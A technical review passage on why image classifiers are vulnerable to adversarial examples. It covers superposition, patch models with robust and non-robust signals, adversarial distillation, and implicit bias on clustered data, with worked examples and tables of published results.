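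When the number of dimensions m equalled the number of classes k, each class had its own perpendicular direction, and none of 1,000 attacks succeeded at any budget tested. With m fixed, robust accuracy fell steadily as k grew. Superposition alone can therefore make a network vulnerable, even on data that a network with more dimensions classifies robustly.

Whether attacks transferred between networks depended on the data. When the inputs were independent, networks with different random starting points arranged their classes differently, and only 5% of attacks transferred. When neighbouring classes tended to appear together, the networks arranged them in nearly the same way, and 98% of attacks transferred. This complicates the test that Crawford and colleagues use to separate bugs from features. Under that test, an attack that also fools copies of the network would probably count as exploiting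 a feature of the data, but here it exploits a shared way of packing the classes.

Stevinson and colleagues also trained vision transformers, a common type of image network, with a narrow layer before the class scores. An attack that turned a truck into a car also raised the score for "ship" and lowered the score for "horse", as predicted from the overlaps. On CIFAR-10, the correlation between predicted and actual side effects was 0.89 with two dimensions for the ten classes, and 0.16 with ten dimensions. Some of the agreement with two dimensions is automatic, because no score can change without affecting the others. The two-dimensional network also had lower standard accuracy, at 58.7% compared with 89.3% for the ten-dimensional one.

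Without a narrow layer, stronger weight decay had a similar effect. It reduced the network's effective dimensions from 29 to 6, and the correlation rose from 0.14 to 0.79. Overlap between class directions thus explains little about attacks on a lightly regularised ten-class network, though features in earlier layers may also interfere. Stevinson and colleagues claim only that superposition is sufficient for vulnerability, and that other weaknesses may matter more in networks with more dimensions than they need.

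### Indirect evidence from a larger network

Nobody knows the true features of a real image network, so nobody can count its features per dimension. Gorton and Lewis instead used a *sparse autoencoder*, a second, small network that learns a list of directions, here eight times as many as the layer has dimensions. It reconstructs each of the layer's outputs as a weighted sum of a few of these directions. If many features share the layer's dimensions, this reconstruction should be less accurate.

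Gorton and Lewis compared four ResNet-18 networks trained on ImageNet with ℓ2 budgets of 0, 1, 3 and 5. When the autoencoder could use 8, 16 or 32 directions per output, it reconstructed the more robust networks more accurately. They concluded that adversarial training reduces superposition in real networks too, and wrote that they had no other hypothesis for the lower error.

An autoencoder can reconstruct one network's activations better than another's even when neither network uses superposition. Suppose one network activates 10 perpendicular features per image and another activates 30. An autoencoder limited to 16 directions per image can reconstruct the first exactly but not the second. Adversarial training might therefore reduce reconstruction error simply by making a network respond to fewer features in each image.

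In the last group of layers of the standard network, an average of 126 of the autoencoder's directions were active for ordinary images, 128 for images altered by a one-step attack and 351 for images altered by PGD. Interference would produce such a rise, but so might any input unlike the ordinary images used to train the autoencoder.

### Discarding weak features

Gorton and Lewis's experiments do not show how adversarial training reduces superposition. *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?* argues that the network discards its non-robust features, leaving fewer to store. To test this, the study used the same network of 100 features and 20 hidden units, but made 30 features strong, with values up to 6, and 70 weak, with values up to 0.2. It compared standard and adversarial training at four levels of sparsity, with features absent from 78%, 80%, 88% or 90% of inputs.

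The adversarially trained network dropped exactly the 70 weak features at every sparsity level, while standard training dropped none at the two sparsest levels. The study counts a feature as dropped if the length of its direction is below 0.01, compared with about 1 for a fully represented feature. A feature that standard training kept might still be very faint, but the features that adversarial training dropped were practically gone.

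The design made this outcome likely. The strong features are 30 times as large as the weak ones, and the attack budget is a tenth of the average input length, or about 1. The adversary can therefore change a weak feature by five times its largest possible value. Ignoring the weak features adds little to the loss because, under squared error, a weak feature contributes 1/900 as much as a strong one.

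The task also has no labels, so "non-robust" here just means small. In classification, a small signal can be the best predictor, as x2 is in the two-signal example, and dropping it lowers accuracy. The result still agrees with the linear model, in which adversarial training drops a signal once the perturbation budget exceeds its size.

### Cleaning or discarding?

In Allen-Zhu and Li's theory, adversarial training can clean every feature without losing any, because the feature directions are perpendicular and each feature that is present is larger than the perturbation budget. Interference from superposition is harder to remove than the dense mixtures in that theory.

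For 100 directions of length 1 in 20 dimensions, the squared overlaps of a feature with the other 99 must add up to at least 4 on average, however the network arranges them. Cutting the adversary's advantage from a factor of 2.2 to 1.4 would mean keeping only 40 features, or shortening the directions and so weakening the readings. The two theories therefore apply to different conditions:

| Conditions | Effect of adversarial training |
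|---|---|
| Each feature has its own dimension and exceeds the budget | Cleans the features and keeps them |
| More features than dimensions, all equally strong | Drops some features at intermediate sparsity |
| Many features far smaller than the budget | Drops the small ones |

Photographs probably contain features of all these kinds, so a real network may clean some features and discard others. We can't tell these effects apart from the autoencoder's reconstruction error, because either one could lower it.

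A better test would follow individual features through adversarial training. One could train a network in the standard way, extract its features with a sparse autoencoder, and then continue with adversarial training. One would then try to predict each feature's original activation on new, unaltered images from the same layer of the adversarially trained network. If adversarial training only cleans features, nearly all of them should remain predictable, while their responses to small perturbations shrink. If it discards features, some should become unpredictable, mainly those that are small compared with the shift an adversary can cause. Some features will fail to match even between two standard networks with different random starting points, so comparing two such networks would provide a baseline.

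### Does it matter if neurons are clean?

Part of the original case for superposition was that single neurons often respond to unrelated things, such as cat faces and the fronts of cars. Cammarata argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026) that researchers had misread this evidence. He estimates that about 90% of neurons in the language model Qwen3-32B have one main job if positive and negative activations are counted separately. Shone and Dunlap found in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (2026) that a neuron contributes two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled.

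Superposition is possible even if each neuron has only one meaning. As *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* points out, superposition is one possible explanation for the observation that a neuron has several meanings. A transformer's layers also communicate through a shared list of numbers called the *residual stream*, and Linsefors (2026), in *I don’t expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, expects features to overlap there but not in the neurons. The language model Llama 3 8B, for example, has 4,096 numbers in its residual stream and must use them to score more than 128,000 possible next tokens (words or pieces of words), or about 31 tokens per dimension.

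The neuron studies also give most weight to strong activations, while an adversary can use many faint ones. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) removed the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations in a language model and raised its loss by only 2.9%, which shows that faint activations matter little on ordinary text. Judged by strong activations, a neuron that mixes many features would also appear to represent only one, because only its main feature activates it strongly.

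Cammarata's results on image networks challenge the toy models more directly. The toy models assume that a network with too few dimensions makes unrelated features share them. Cammarata trained image networks across a 300-fold range of sizes and found that the smaller ones learned broader concepts instead, such as one neuron for many kinds of car. If image classifiers usually do this, superposition may explain fewer of their adversarial examples than the toy models suggest.

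These networks would also allow a direct test of whether tangled neurons make a network fragile. Almost no neurons in the last layer of InceptionV1, an older image network, were easy to interpret. Cammarata found that 99–100% were in a version with a changed architecture but the same size and training data. Attacking both versions would show whether the more interpretable one takes larger perturbations to fool. If it doesn't, tangled neurons were probably not what made InceptionV1 fragile.

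## Image-like data with strong, sparse and weak, dense features

The theories of purification and superposition trace fragility to how a network arranges its weights. The linear model of Tsipras and colleagues traces it to the data, but its inputs don't resemble images, and its fragile signals hold information that the robust one lacks. Li and Li (2024), in *Adversarial Training Can Provably Improve Robustness*, studied data that resemble photographs a little more. Each class has a robust signal and a fragile one, and either is enough to identify the class, so a network doesn't need the fragile one to be accurate. They proved that standard training still leads the network to rely more on the fragile signal.

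### Patches with two kinds of signal

An input consists of P patches, each a list of d numbers that stands for a small region of a picture. There are k equally common classes. Each class j has a robust direction u_j and a non-robust direction v_j, both of length 1. Every direction lies along its own coordinate, so no two overlap. An input of class y contains two kinds of patch:

- A strong patch is α·u_y plus Gaussian noise.
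- A weak patch is β·v_y plus Gaussian noise.

The strengths α and β are positive and may vary from patch to patch. Li and Li make two assumptions about them:

1. α ≫ β for every strong patch and every weak patch.
2. Σ α^τ ≪ Σ β^τ for some power τ, where the left-hand sum runs over the strong patches and the right-hand sum over the weak ones.

The first assumption means that the robust signal is much stronger wherever it appears. The second means that there are enough weak patches to outweigh the strong ones, even after raising every strength to the power τ. The proofs take τ to be at least 3, which greatly reduces the weak patches' relative contribution. Li and Li compare the strong patches to a cat's ears or an elephant's nose, and the weak ones to animal texture blended into a background. The noise in a patch has about the same norm as the weak signal, so a weak patch looks like noise to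 a person. A filter can still detect the signal because very little of the noise lies along any one coordinate.

The learner is a convolutional network with one hidden layer. Each class i has its own filters w, and its score adds up their responses to all the patches:

F_i(X) = Σ_w Σ_p σ(w·x_p)

Here σ is a smoothed ReLU. It is zero for negative inputs, z³/(3c²) for z between 0 and a small threshold c, and z − 2c/3 above c. Its output therefore grows very slowly at first and then linearly.

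A network can fit the training data almost perfectly with filters that point only along the robust directions, or with filters that point only along the non-robust ones. Which solution it reaches depends on how training proceeds from its small random starting weights.

### The race between the two directions

Let A be the part of a filter that points along its class's robust direction, and B the part along the non-robust direction. At the start, both are tiny, so every response lies in the cubic part of σ. The slope there is proportional to z², and a gradient step multiplies it by the strength of the patch once more. The growth in each step is therefore

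growth of A ∝ A² · Σ α³

growth of B ∝ B² · Σ β³

Each direction grows faster as it gets larger, so a small lead soon becomes a large one. A direction with sum S and starting value A₀ starts growing rapidly after a time proportional to 1/(S·A₀).

Suppose an input has two strong patches of strength 1 and 100,000 weak patches of strength 0.1. The sum of the cubed strengths is 2 for the robust direction and 100,000 × 0.1³ = 100 for the non-robust one. From equal starting values, the non-robust direction starts growing rapidly 50 times sooner, and the robust one has grown by only about 2% by then. The network soon classifies the training examples confidently, so the gradient of the loss shrinks towards zero and the robust direction stays near its starting value.

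Li and Li prove that, for large d, a network given standard training classifies every training example and almost every new input correctly, even when the robust signal is missing from the input. But an ℓ∞ adversary whose budget ε is slightly above β, and far below α, can fool it on almost every input. In each weak patch, the adversary subtracts β·v_y and adds ε times the non-robust direction of another class. The two changes affect different coordinates, so together they stay within the budget. As in the linear model, the attack doesn't depend on the network's weights, so it transfers to other networks.

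### How many weak patches a photograph would need

Because signal strength is cubed, the second assumption is hard to meet when the weak signal is very faint. If the weak patches are half as strong as the strong patches, there must be more than 8 times as many of them. If they are a tenth as strong, there must be more than 1,000 times as many.

A CIFAR-10 image has 1,024 positions for a small filter. If one position held a strong patch and all the others held weak ones, the weak patches could together beat the strong one only if its signal were at most about 10 times as strong as theirs. With the weak signal at the usual budget of 8 brightness steps, that limit is about 80 steps. Beating a clear edge of 100 steps that covers 20 positions would take about 39,000 weak positions. An ImageNet image at the usual size of 224 by 224 pixels has 50,176 positions, so most of the image would have to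 carry the weak signal.

This calculation treats brightness steps as signal strengths, which is only a rough guide. Real networks also commonly use an ordinary ReLU, whose slope is constant once a filter responds. Growth would then depend on the plain sum of the strengths, so weak patches at a tenth of the strength would need to be only 10 times as numerous to match the strong ones. The network would learn both directions in proportion to their sums, and neither would grow increasingly faster than the other. With the cubic start, weak patches must be more numerous for the network to favor their direction, but it then favors that direction more heavily.

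### What adversarial training changes

In Li and Li's version of adversarial training, the attacker lowers the correct class's score with one large gradient step, limited to ε per coordinate. Training against this attack has two phases.

At first the weights are so small that the gradient is tiny, and the attack hardly changes the input. The network therefore learns the non-robust direction first, as in standard training. Once that direction has grown enough, the attack can remove the whole weak signal, because ε is larger than β. A patch without a signal adds nothing to B, so the non-robust direction stops growing.

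The attack can also weaken the strong patches, but only from α to α − ε. With a budget of 0.11 in the example above, the sum for the robust direction falls from 2 to 2 × 0.89³ = 1.41, while the sum for the non-robust direction falls from 100 to 0. The robust direction keeps growing until it dominates the filters.

Li and Li also simulated the process with two classes, one strong patch of strength 2, and 15 weak patches of strength 1. Under adversarial training, the network first reached perfect standard accuracy with zero robust accuracy. After about 150 epochs, the robust direction and the robust accuracy began to rise.

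### A gap in the robustness guarantee

The assumptions of the theorem on adversarial training don't imply its conclusion that the trained network resists every ℓ∞ change within the budget on almost every new input. The proof accounts for an attack that weakens the correct signal, but not for one that also adds the robust direction of a wrong class to every patch.

In the example, the adversary can add 0.11 of a wrong class's robust direction to all 100,002 patches. If the filters point along the robust directions and respond in the straight part of σ, the wrong class's score rises by about 11,000, while the correct class keeps 2 × 0.89 = 1.78. In the cubic part, the corresponding figures are 133 and 1.41. Li and Li's appendix treats the number of patches as a constant and leaves it out of such bounds. But the number can't be small here, because the network learns the weak direction first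 only if there are enough weak patches. Whenever it does so and ε exceeds β, adding a wrong robust direction to every patch defeats a network of this kind.

The simulation's perturbation budget of 1.2 is too large for a strong signal of strength 2. The adversary can make the two classes identical by moving each input halfway towards the other class, which changes each coordinate by at most 1. No classifier can have a true robust accuracy above 50% on that data, so if PGD gives a higher figure, it has missed the worst perturbation.

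This doesn't affect the explanation of which direction grows during training. A robust classifier also exists for the larger example. It could count only the patches where a robust direction exceeds 0.5, because a change of 0.11 can't create or remove such a patch. Li and Li's network has no cut-off like this, but the thresholds in the purification model have the same effect.

### Tests on digits and photographs

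Real images don't come with labelled directions, so Li and Li built test sets that were each meant to contain only one kind of feature. They rebuilt images from a reference network's last-layer values, as Ilyas and colleagues had done for their robust training set. They used a network with standard training for the "non-robust" set and one with adversarial training for the "robust" set, and tested new networks on both. The ℓ∞ budget was 0.3 for the handwritten digits of MNIST, and 8/255 for CIFAR-10 and for SVHN, a set of house-number photographs.

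| Data and training | Standard accuracy | Robust accuracy | "Non-robust" set | "Robust" set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, standard | 99.56% | 0.04% | 88.11% | 44.61% |
| MNIST, adversarial | 99.41% | 94.43% | 39.49% | 69.19% |
| CIFAR-10, standard | 95.74% | 0.00% | 91.79% | 61.26% |
| CIFAR-10, adversarial | 86.28% | 45.13% | 10.88% | 67.88% |
| SVHN, standard | 96.84% | 0.16% | 73.91% | 65.38% |
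| SVHN, adversarial | 91.99% | 58.55% | 35.50% | 77.04% |

The changes all go in the direction the theory predicts, but their sizes match it less well. On CIFAR-10, adversarial training cut accuracy on the non-robust set to about chance, but raised accuracy on the robust set by less than 7 points. In the theory, standard training leaves the robust direction almost unlearned, so a standard network should do little better than chance on the robust set, but its accuracy there was between 44.61% and 65.38%. Either real networks learn much of both kinds of feature, or the "robust" images still contain fragile signals, as Crawford and colleagues found for images made in much the same way.

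The theory doesn't explain why standard accuracy on CIFAR-10 falls from 95.74% to 86.28%. In the model, the robust direction identifies the class just as accurately as the non-robust one, so switching between them doesn't reduce accuracy.

Li and Li also attacked CIFAR-10 networks by changing an image so that its last-layer values in a separate reference network moved towards those of a random image from a target class. On the cat–dog and car–plane pairs, attacks through a standard reference network fooled another standard network 54% to 80% of the time. Attacks through an adversarially trained reference network succeeded 1% to 11% of the time. Li and Li concluded that adversarial examples come mainly from non-robust features.

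Part of this result follows from the design. Adversarial training makes a network's last-layer values hard to change within the budget, so attacks through such a network are bound to be weak. Weaknesses that the two standard networks share could also be mistaken for features of the data, as in the test by Crawford and colleagues.

### Features that a network fails to learn

Li and Li adapted their patches from an earlier model by Allen-Zhu and Li, in which several features can identify the same class. Zhou and Pei used that earlier model, together with dense mixtures, to argue that adversarial training can fail to learn a class's second feature. To address this, they started adversarial training from a standard network's weights and used its softened predictions as targets. On CIFAR-10 with a ResNet-18, this gave 83.45% standard accuracy and 51.87% under AutoAttack, compared with 83.92% and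 43.77% for ordinary adversarial training.

Zhou and Pei's method starts from weights that already contain the missing features. Removing that step lowered standard accuracy and accuracy under PGD by only about one point each, which suggests that missing features are not the main problem. Network size mattered more. With an existing method that also learns from a standard network, a large network gained about 2 points of standard accuracy and 3 points under PGD over ordinary adversarial training, while ResNet-18 lost about 6 points of each. Zhou and Pei suggest that a standard network's predictions are too hard for a small network to learn under attack.

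Lee and Chung (2026), in *Toward Understanding Adversarial Distillation*, built a patch model around this kind of mismatch. In adversarial distillation, a student network trains on attacked images to match the predicted probabilities of a robust teacher, but a more robust teacher sometimes produces a less robust student.

Lee and Chung's model has two classes, and each training image has one signal patch among patches of pure noise. The signal lies along u in most images and along v in a few. The two signals are equally strong and both are robust, but Lee and Chung force the student's weights to have no component along v, to represent a network too small to learn it. During training, the adversary may change only the signal patch, a restriction they take from *On the Clean Generalization and Robust Overfitting in Adversarial Training* (2023), a companion study to Li and Li's.

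The student always learns u. The outcome depends on the few images that it cannot learn robustly. If the teacher assigns the correct label probability t and the student assigns it s, training pushes the student's score for that label up in proportion to t − s. On an image whose signal the student can't detect, s starts near 0.5. A teacher that can't detect v either also assigns 0.5, so there is almost no push. A teacher that has learned v assigns nearly 1, so training keeps pushing the student's score up, and the student can raise it only by memorising the noise in that particular image.

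Lee and Chung proved that the memorised noise also makes the student less robust on other images, because an adversary can add the memorised pattern to a new image within the budget and the student responds to it. Robust error is then at least about 50%, even on images with the signal u. Ordinary adversarial training, whose labels are always certain, fails in the same way. With an uncertain teacher, robust error tends to zero throughout the training period the theorem covers, which is longer than the other two methods take to memorise the noise.

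The evidence from real images comes from 60 networks of each of four designs, trained on CIFAR-10 using six robust training methods with ten random starting points each. Some of the 50,000 training images were misclassified by all 60 networks of a given design, even at the point where each network was most robust. There were 8,979 such images for the small MobileNet-V2 and 1,559 for the large WideResNet-34-10. A second experiment used five distillation methods to compare a teacher that was very confident on such images with one that was uncertain. Students of the confident teacher averaged 40.68% accuracy under AutoAttack, and students of the uncertain one averaged 50.59%. Between its peak and the end of training, robust accuracy fell by 7.23 points with the confident teacher and 0.53 with the uncertain one.

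Across a larger collection of teachers, a teacher's uncertainty on these images predicted its student's robustness well, while the teacher's own robustness was negatively related to the student's. But a teacher that is uncertain on hard images may give softer predictions on all images. If soft labels help because of features that several classes share, as Wei and colleagues argue, such a teacher would also produce more robust students. Softening the labels only on the images the student can't learn would help separate the two explanations.

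### Assumed labels and measured ones

Li and Li call the strong directions in their model "robust" and the weak ones "non-robust". *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?* took its strong and weak features from this model, and describes their match with the original terms as approximate. Ilyas and colleagues, and later Mouton and colleagues, instead define robustness by whether a feature still correlates with the correct class after an attack. The two definitions can disagree even on Li and Li's data.

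In the example with 100,002 patches and two classes, one feature sums the robust direction of class 1 over all patches and subtracts the same sum for class 2. Its value is 2 or −2, depending on the class. An ℓ∞ adversary with a budget of 0.11 can shift each of the two sums by 0.11 per patch, or about 22,000 in total. After dividing by 2 to normalize the feature, its robust usefulness is about −11,000. The same calculation for the non-robust directions starts from a value of 10,000 and gives −1.2. Both features are non-robust by the correlation definition, but the one built from the "robust" directions has much lower robust usefulness.

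A feature that counts only the patches whose value along a robust direction exceeds 0.5 has a robust usefulness of about 1. The same direction can therefore be used in both a fragile function and a robust one.

The names "robust" and "non-robust" also depend on the ℓ∞ norm. Erasing the weak signal from all 100,000 patches takes an ℓ2 change of length 0.1 × √100,000 = 31.6, while erasing the strong signal from two patches takes only 1.41. The weak signal needs the larger ℓ2 change whenever training favors the weak direction, because a weak signal with the larger sum of cubes also has the larger sum of squares. Li and Li write that their results extend easily to the ℓ2 norm, but that would need a separate budget for each patch, because the strong signal is easier to erase with one ℓ2 budget for the whole input.

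## Clustered data, where networks average features

In the patch model, standard training makes a network rely on a weak signal although a strong one is available, but clustered data has no weak signal. Each class consists of several groups of inputs, and every group lies far from all the others. A classifier that recognises the groups one by one resists large perturbations, but Frei, Vardi and colleagues (2023) proved in *The Double-Edged Sword of Implicit Bias* that training finds a fragile network instead. This network adds up the signals of all the groups in a class, so an adversary can reverse the total by changing each signal very slightly.

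### A hundred clusters

Suppose the input has 10,000 coordinates and the data form 100 clusters, 50 for each label. The cluster centres μ₁ to μ₁₀₀ are perpendicular vectors of length 1. An input is a randomly chosen centre plus Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.01 per coordinate. The noise vector is about as long as the centre, but its component in any fixed direction is small.

One possible classifier projects the input onto every centre, adds the projections for the positive class and subtracts those for the negative class. An input from a positive cluster has a projection of about 1 on its own centre and about 0 on the other 99, so its score is about 1. The noise in the score has a standard deviation of 0.1, so this sum classifier is practically never wrong on unaltered inputs.

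An ℓ2 adversary can lower the projection on each positive centre by 0.01 and raise it on each negative centre by the same amount. These 100 changes lower the score from 1 to 0. Their combined length is 0.01 × √100 = 0.1, so a slightly larger change in the same direction flips the answer.

This attack hardly affects a classifier that assigns each input to its nearest centre. The input's projection on its own centre is still about 0.99, and its projections on the others stay close to zero. To change the answer, the adversary has to move the input closer to a centre of the other class. Two centres are √2 apart, so the boundary is halfway between them, 0.707 from each.

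No classifier can do better than that. Min and Vidal (2025), in *Gradient Flow Provably Learns Robust Classifiers for Orthonormal GMMs*, proved that at a budget of √2/2 every classifier has an error rate of at least the smaller class's share of the clusters, which is half here. They also proved that the most accurate classifier for unaltered inputs is almost exactly the nearest-centre rule. Accuracy and robustness therefore don't conflict on this data, unlike in the linear model of Tsipras and colleagues.

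### What Frei and colleagues proved

The theorem covers ReLU networks with one hidden layer and any number of neurons. Each neuron may have a threshold, and training adjusts both layers. The main assumptions for d coordinates and k clusters are:

- The centres have length √d, and the noise has a standard deviation of at most 1 per coordinate.
- The centres are nearly perpendicular, and k is small compared with d.
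- Each label has at least a share c of the clusters.
- The training set has at least k·ln²(d) examples, and training reaches a loss low enough that the network classifies all of them correctly.

A robust network exists under these assumptions. It has one neuron per cluster, which activates only when the input's projection onto that cluster's centre is more than half the centre's length. The network classifies almost every new input correctly, and changing its answer requires a perturbation longer than √d/8, an eighth of a centre's length.

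Frei and colleagues study gradient flow, which is gradient descent with infinitely small steps, and find that it approaches a different network. This network also classifies almost every new input correctly, but a perturbation of length at most a constant times √(d/(c²k)) flips its answer. As a fraction of a centre's length, this radius shrinks in proportion to 1/√k, while the robust network's radius stays the same.

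The perturbation is a small multiple of the signed sum of all the centres, as in the example. It doesn't depend on the network's weights or on anything about the input except its label, so one perturbation works on almost all inputs of a class and on every network that training might reach. Adding neurons doesn't make the network more robust. A nearest-neighbour rule, which copies the label of the closest training example, is far more robust on tightly clustered data of this kind.

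The condition on k is strict. With perpendicular centres, 100 clusters would need more than eight billion dimensions at the largest allowed noise, and about 44,000 if the noise were about 1/200 as long as the centres. Fragility also appears in much smaller problems. In one of Min and Vidal's 2025 experiments, a ReLU network trained on 20 clusters in 2,000 dimensions was fragile, as were a deeper network, a network with another common activation function and a linear classifier.

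*Gradient Methods Provably Converge to Non-Robust Networks* (2022) had earlier shown the same bias when the individual training points are nearly perpendicular. This condition requires fewer training points than coordinates, and the result covers only attacks on the training points. Frei and colleagues extended it to new inputs and large training sets.

### Why training favours the sum

Many networks fit the training data, and the *implicit bias* of a training method is its tendency to reach some of them rather than others. Frei and colleagues use a known result about this bias. Once a network of this type classifies every training example correctly, gradient flow with the usual losses keeps increasing the weights, and their direction converges. The final direction satisfies the first-order conditions for the problem of finding the smallest weights that give every training example a score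 of at least 1 on the correct side.

The example shows why small weights favour the sum. Measure a network's size as half the sum of its squared weights, and ignore the noise. A network with one neuron per class, pointing along the sum of that class's centres, needs a size of 14.1 to give every centre a score of 1. A network with one neuron per cluster needs a size of 100, and the thresholds that make it robust would add to that. (First-order conditions don't guarantee the smallest possible weights, so this comparison is a guide and not a proof. Frei and colleagues proved fragility for every network that meets the conditions.)

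The result describes the limit of training for an unlimited time. Training can approach such a limit very slowly, so a network may not be robust when training stops, even if the limit is. Smorodinsky, Gimpelson and Safran (2026), in *On the Rate of Convergence of GD in Non-linear Neural Networks*, studied two neurons and two training points, at −1 and 1 on a line. The most robust boundary is at 0. Gradient descent moves the boundary towards 0, but for almost all starting weights the distance shrinks only in proportion to 1/ln(t) after t steps. At that rate, halving the distance reached after a thousand steps takes until about step one million, and halving it again takes until about step one trillion.

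### How each neuron comes to average

In *Feature Averaging*, Li, Pan and colleagues (2024) instead studied training over a finite number of steps. They fixed the output weights of a ReLU network and trained the rest by gradient descent from very small random weights. They proved that every neuron's weights come close to a multiple of the sum of its class's centres, with each centre contributing almost equally. The resulting network is almost perfectly accurate without an attack, but almost always wrong under attacks of radius of order √(d/k).

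The network averages features because the ReLU has the same slope for every input that activates a neuron, however weakly. A gradient step moves the neuron towards the inputs of its own class that activate it. The noise in this model is as large in norm as the cluster centres, so a neuron with random weights responds to some inputs from every cluster. It therefore moves towards all the centres of its class at about the same rate.

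The proof requires d to be at least of order k¹⁰ and the number of training examples at least of order k⁷. With 100 clusters, d must therefore be at least of order 10²⁰. As with the theorem of Frei and colleagues, these conditions seem much stricter than necessary, since simulations with 10 clusters, 3,072 coordinates and 1,000 examples gave the predicted averages.

Li and colleagues also tested the idea on CIFAR-10. They merged the ten classes into two groups of five and trained new final layers on top of a ResNet-18 pretrained on CIFAR-10. The weights for each group pointed about equally towards all five of its class averages. This result covers only the final layers, whose inputs the earlier network had already separated into clusters. Photographs themselves may not form such clusters, and the earlier layers may not average features.

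### What finer labels change

Li and colleagues proved that the same kind of training gives a different network if the labels name the cluster instead of the class: each neuron then aligns with a single cluster centre. They turn this network into a binary classifier by adding up its probabilities for the positive clusters and subtracting those for the negative ones. This classifier withstands perturbations of order √d, which is the best possible up to a constant factor.

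Finer labels alone don't guarantee robustness. Li and colleagues constructed a network that identifies every cluster correctly, with almost no loss, but is still fragile. Its score for a cluster is the input's projection on that cluster's centre plus the sum of its projections on all centres of the same class. In the example with 100 clusters, the correct cluster scores 2, the other 49 in its class score 1, and the clusters of the other class score 0. A perturbation of length about 0.19 is enough to change the predicted class. Gradient descent doesn't learn this network, so the robustness comes from the combination of finer labels and implicit bias.

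On real images, a ResNet-18 trained with ten labels had higher accuracy under ℓ2 attacks than one trained with two, when both were tested on the two-label task. This held for telling odd digits from even ones and for CIFAR-10 classes merged into two groups. However, the ordinary CIFAR-10 network of Ilyas and colleagues also learned from ten labels and had no robust accuracy. If averaging explains that, the network must be averaging over something finer than the classes, such as poses or breeds, and nobody has labels for all of those.

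### Changing the activation function

Min and Vidal (2024), in *Can Implicit Bias Imply Adversarial Robustness?*, kept the coarse labels and changed the neurons instead. Their *polynomial ReLU* raises the neuron's response to a power p and divides by the length of its weights to the power p − 1:

response = ReLU(wᵀx)^p / ‖w‖^(p−1)

With p = 1 this is the ordinary ReLU. A larger p penalises inputs that point in a different direction from the neuron's weights.

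Early in training, a centre pulls on a neuron of its own class with a strength proportional to c^(p−1), where c is the cosine of the angle between them. Suppose a neuron starts with cosines of 0.02 and 0.01 to two such centres. With p = 1, both pull equally hard, so the closer centre's lead fades. With p = 2, the closer centre pulls twice as hard, which keeps the ratio of the cosines at two to one. With p = 3, it pulls four times as hard, so its lead grows until the neuron points at that centre alone. The smoothed ReLU in the patch model is cubic near zero, so it amplifies early leads in a similar way.

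The weights needed to fit the 100 centres change in the same way. The table compares one neuron per class with one neuron per cluster, without thresholds.

| Power p | Size, one neuron per class | Size, one per cluster | Flips at, one per class | Flips at, one per cluster |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 14.1 | 100 | 0.1 | 0.14 |
| 2 | 100 | 100 | 0.1 | 0.707 |
| 3 | 707 | 100 | 0.1 | 0.707 |

Small weights favour averaging the clusters when p < 2 and keeping them separate when p > 2. The top row shows that aligning each neuron with a single centre isn't enough for robustness. With p = 1 and no thresholds, the adversary can slightly activate all 50 neurons of the other class, and their small responses add up. Raising the responses to a power shrinks the small ones.

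In 2024, Min and Vidal proved part of this and conjectured the rest. Li and colleagues then proved the conjecture for the ordinary ReLU in a slightly different setting. In 2025, Min and Vidal proved that gradient flow with any p above 2 finds a nearly optimal classifier without adversarial training when the clusters are tight. Their proof uses a squared loss and small starting weights, and it assumes that every neuron starts clearly closer to one centre than to the others. Random weights in high dimensions don't satisfy that assumption, but networks with random starting weights still reached the robust solution in their experiments.

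A quadratic classifier can also do well here without knowing the clusters. Emmanouilidis and colleagues fit one Gaussian to each class, with its own covariance. With the exact class means and covariances of the 100 clusters, their classifier would change its prediction only at a distance of about 0.7, because the covariances record which directions each class uses.

The evidence from images is encouraging but doesn't match the theory closely. Min and Vidal trained networks to tell odd handwritten digits from even ones, and a larger p improved accuracy under ℓ∞ attacks and, slightly, without an attack. The theory suggests that the neurons would learn individual digits, but they did not. A larger p also helped networks recognise the ten digits themselves, a task where no class has obvious clusters within it, so some of the gain must have another cause.

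### Fragile sums of robust signals

Whether the clusters in the example provide robust features depends on which functions represent them. A detector for one cluster could return 1 if the input's projection onto that cluster's centre exceeds 0.5, and 0 otherwise. The table compares such detectors with the plain projections under perturbations of ℓ2 norm at most 0.2. The sums subtract the terms for negative clusters.

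| Feature | Usefulness | Robust usefulness |
|---|---|---|
| Projection on one centre | 0.10 | −1.90 |
| Detector for one centre | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Sum of all projections | 0.995 | −0.995 |
| Sum of all detectors | 1 | 1 |

The plain projection onto one cluster centre is non-robust because it is near zero for 99% of inputs, and an adversary can push it the wrong way on each of them. A detector ignores such pushes. Every cluster therefore provides a robust signal, and the fragility comes from how a network extracts and combines these signals.

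Under the definitions, the sum of all projections is still a useful, non-robust feature of the data. One could remove it by shifting each input by about 0.1, which would make the sum zero everywhere but barely move the clusters, so the detectors would work as before. A network trained on the shifted inputs could no longer use the sum, though it might find another fragile combination. As with the dense mixtures in feature purification, the robust signals already contain any information lost by removing the sum.

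The experiment with wrong labels also works on this data, for the same reason as in the purification model. If an adversary attacks the sum with a budget of 0.2 and swaps every label, the smallest-weight linear classifier that fits the altered data is again the sum, ignoring noise, and it classifies unaltered inputs correctly. A network of detectors would instead learn to give every cluster the wrong label. The experiment's success therefore doesn't show that the data contain a fragile signal separate from the robust ones, because a fragile sum of robust signals produces the same result.
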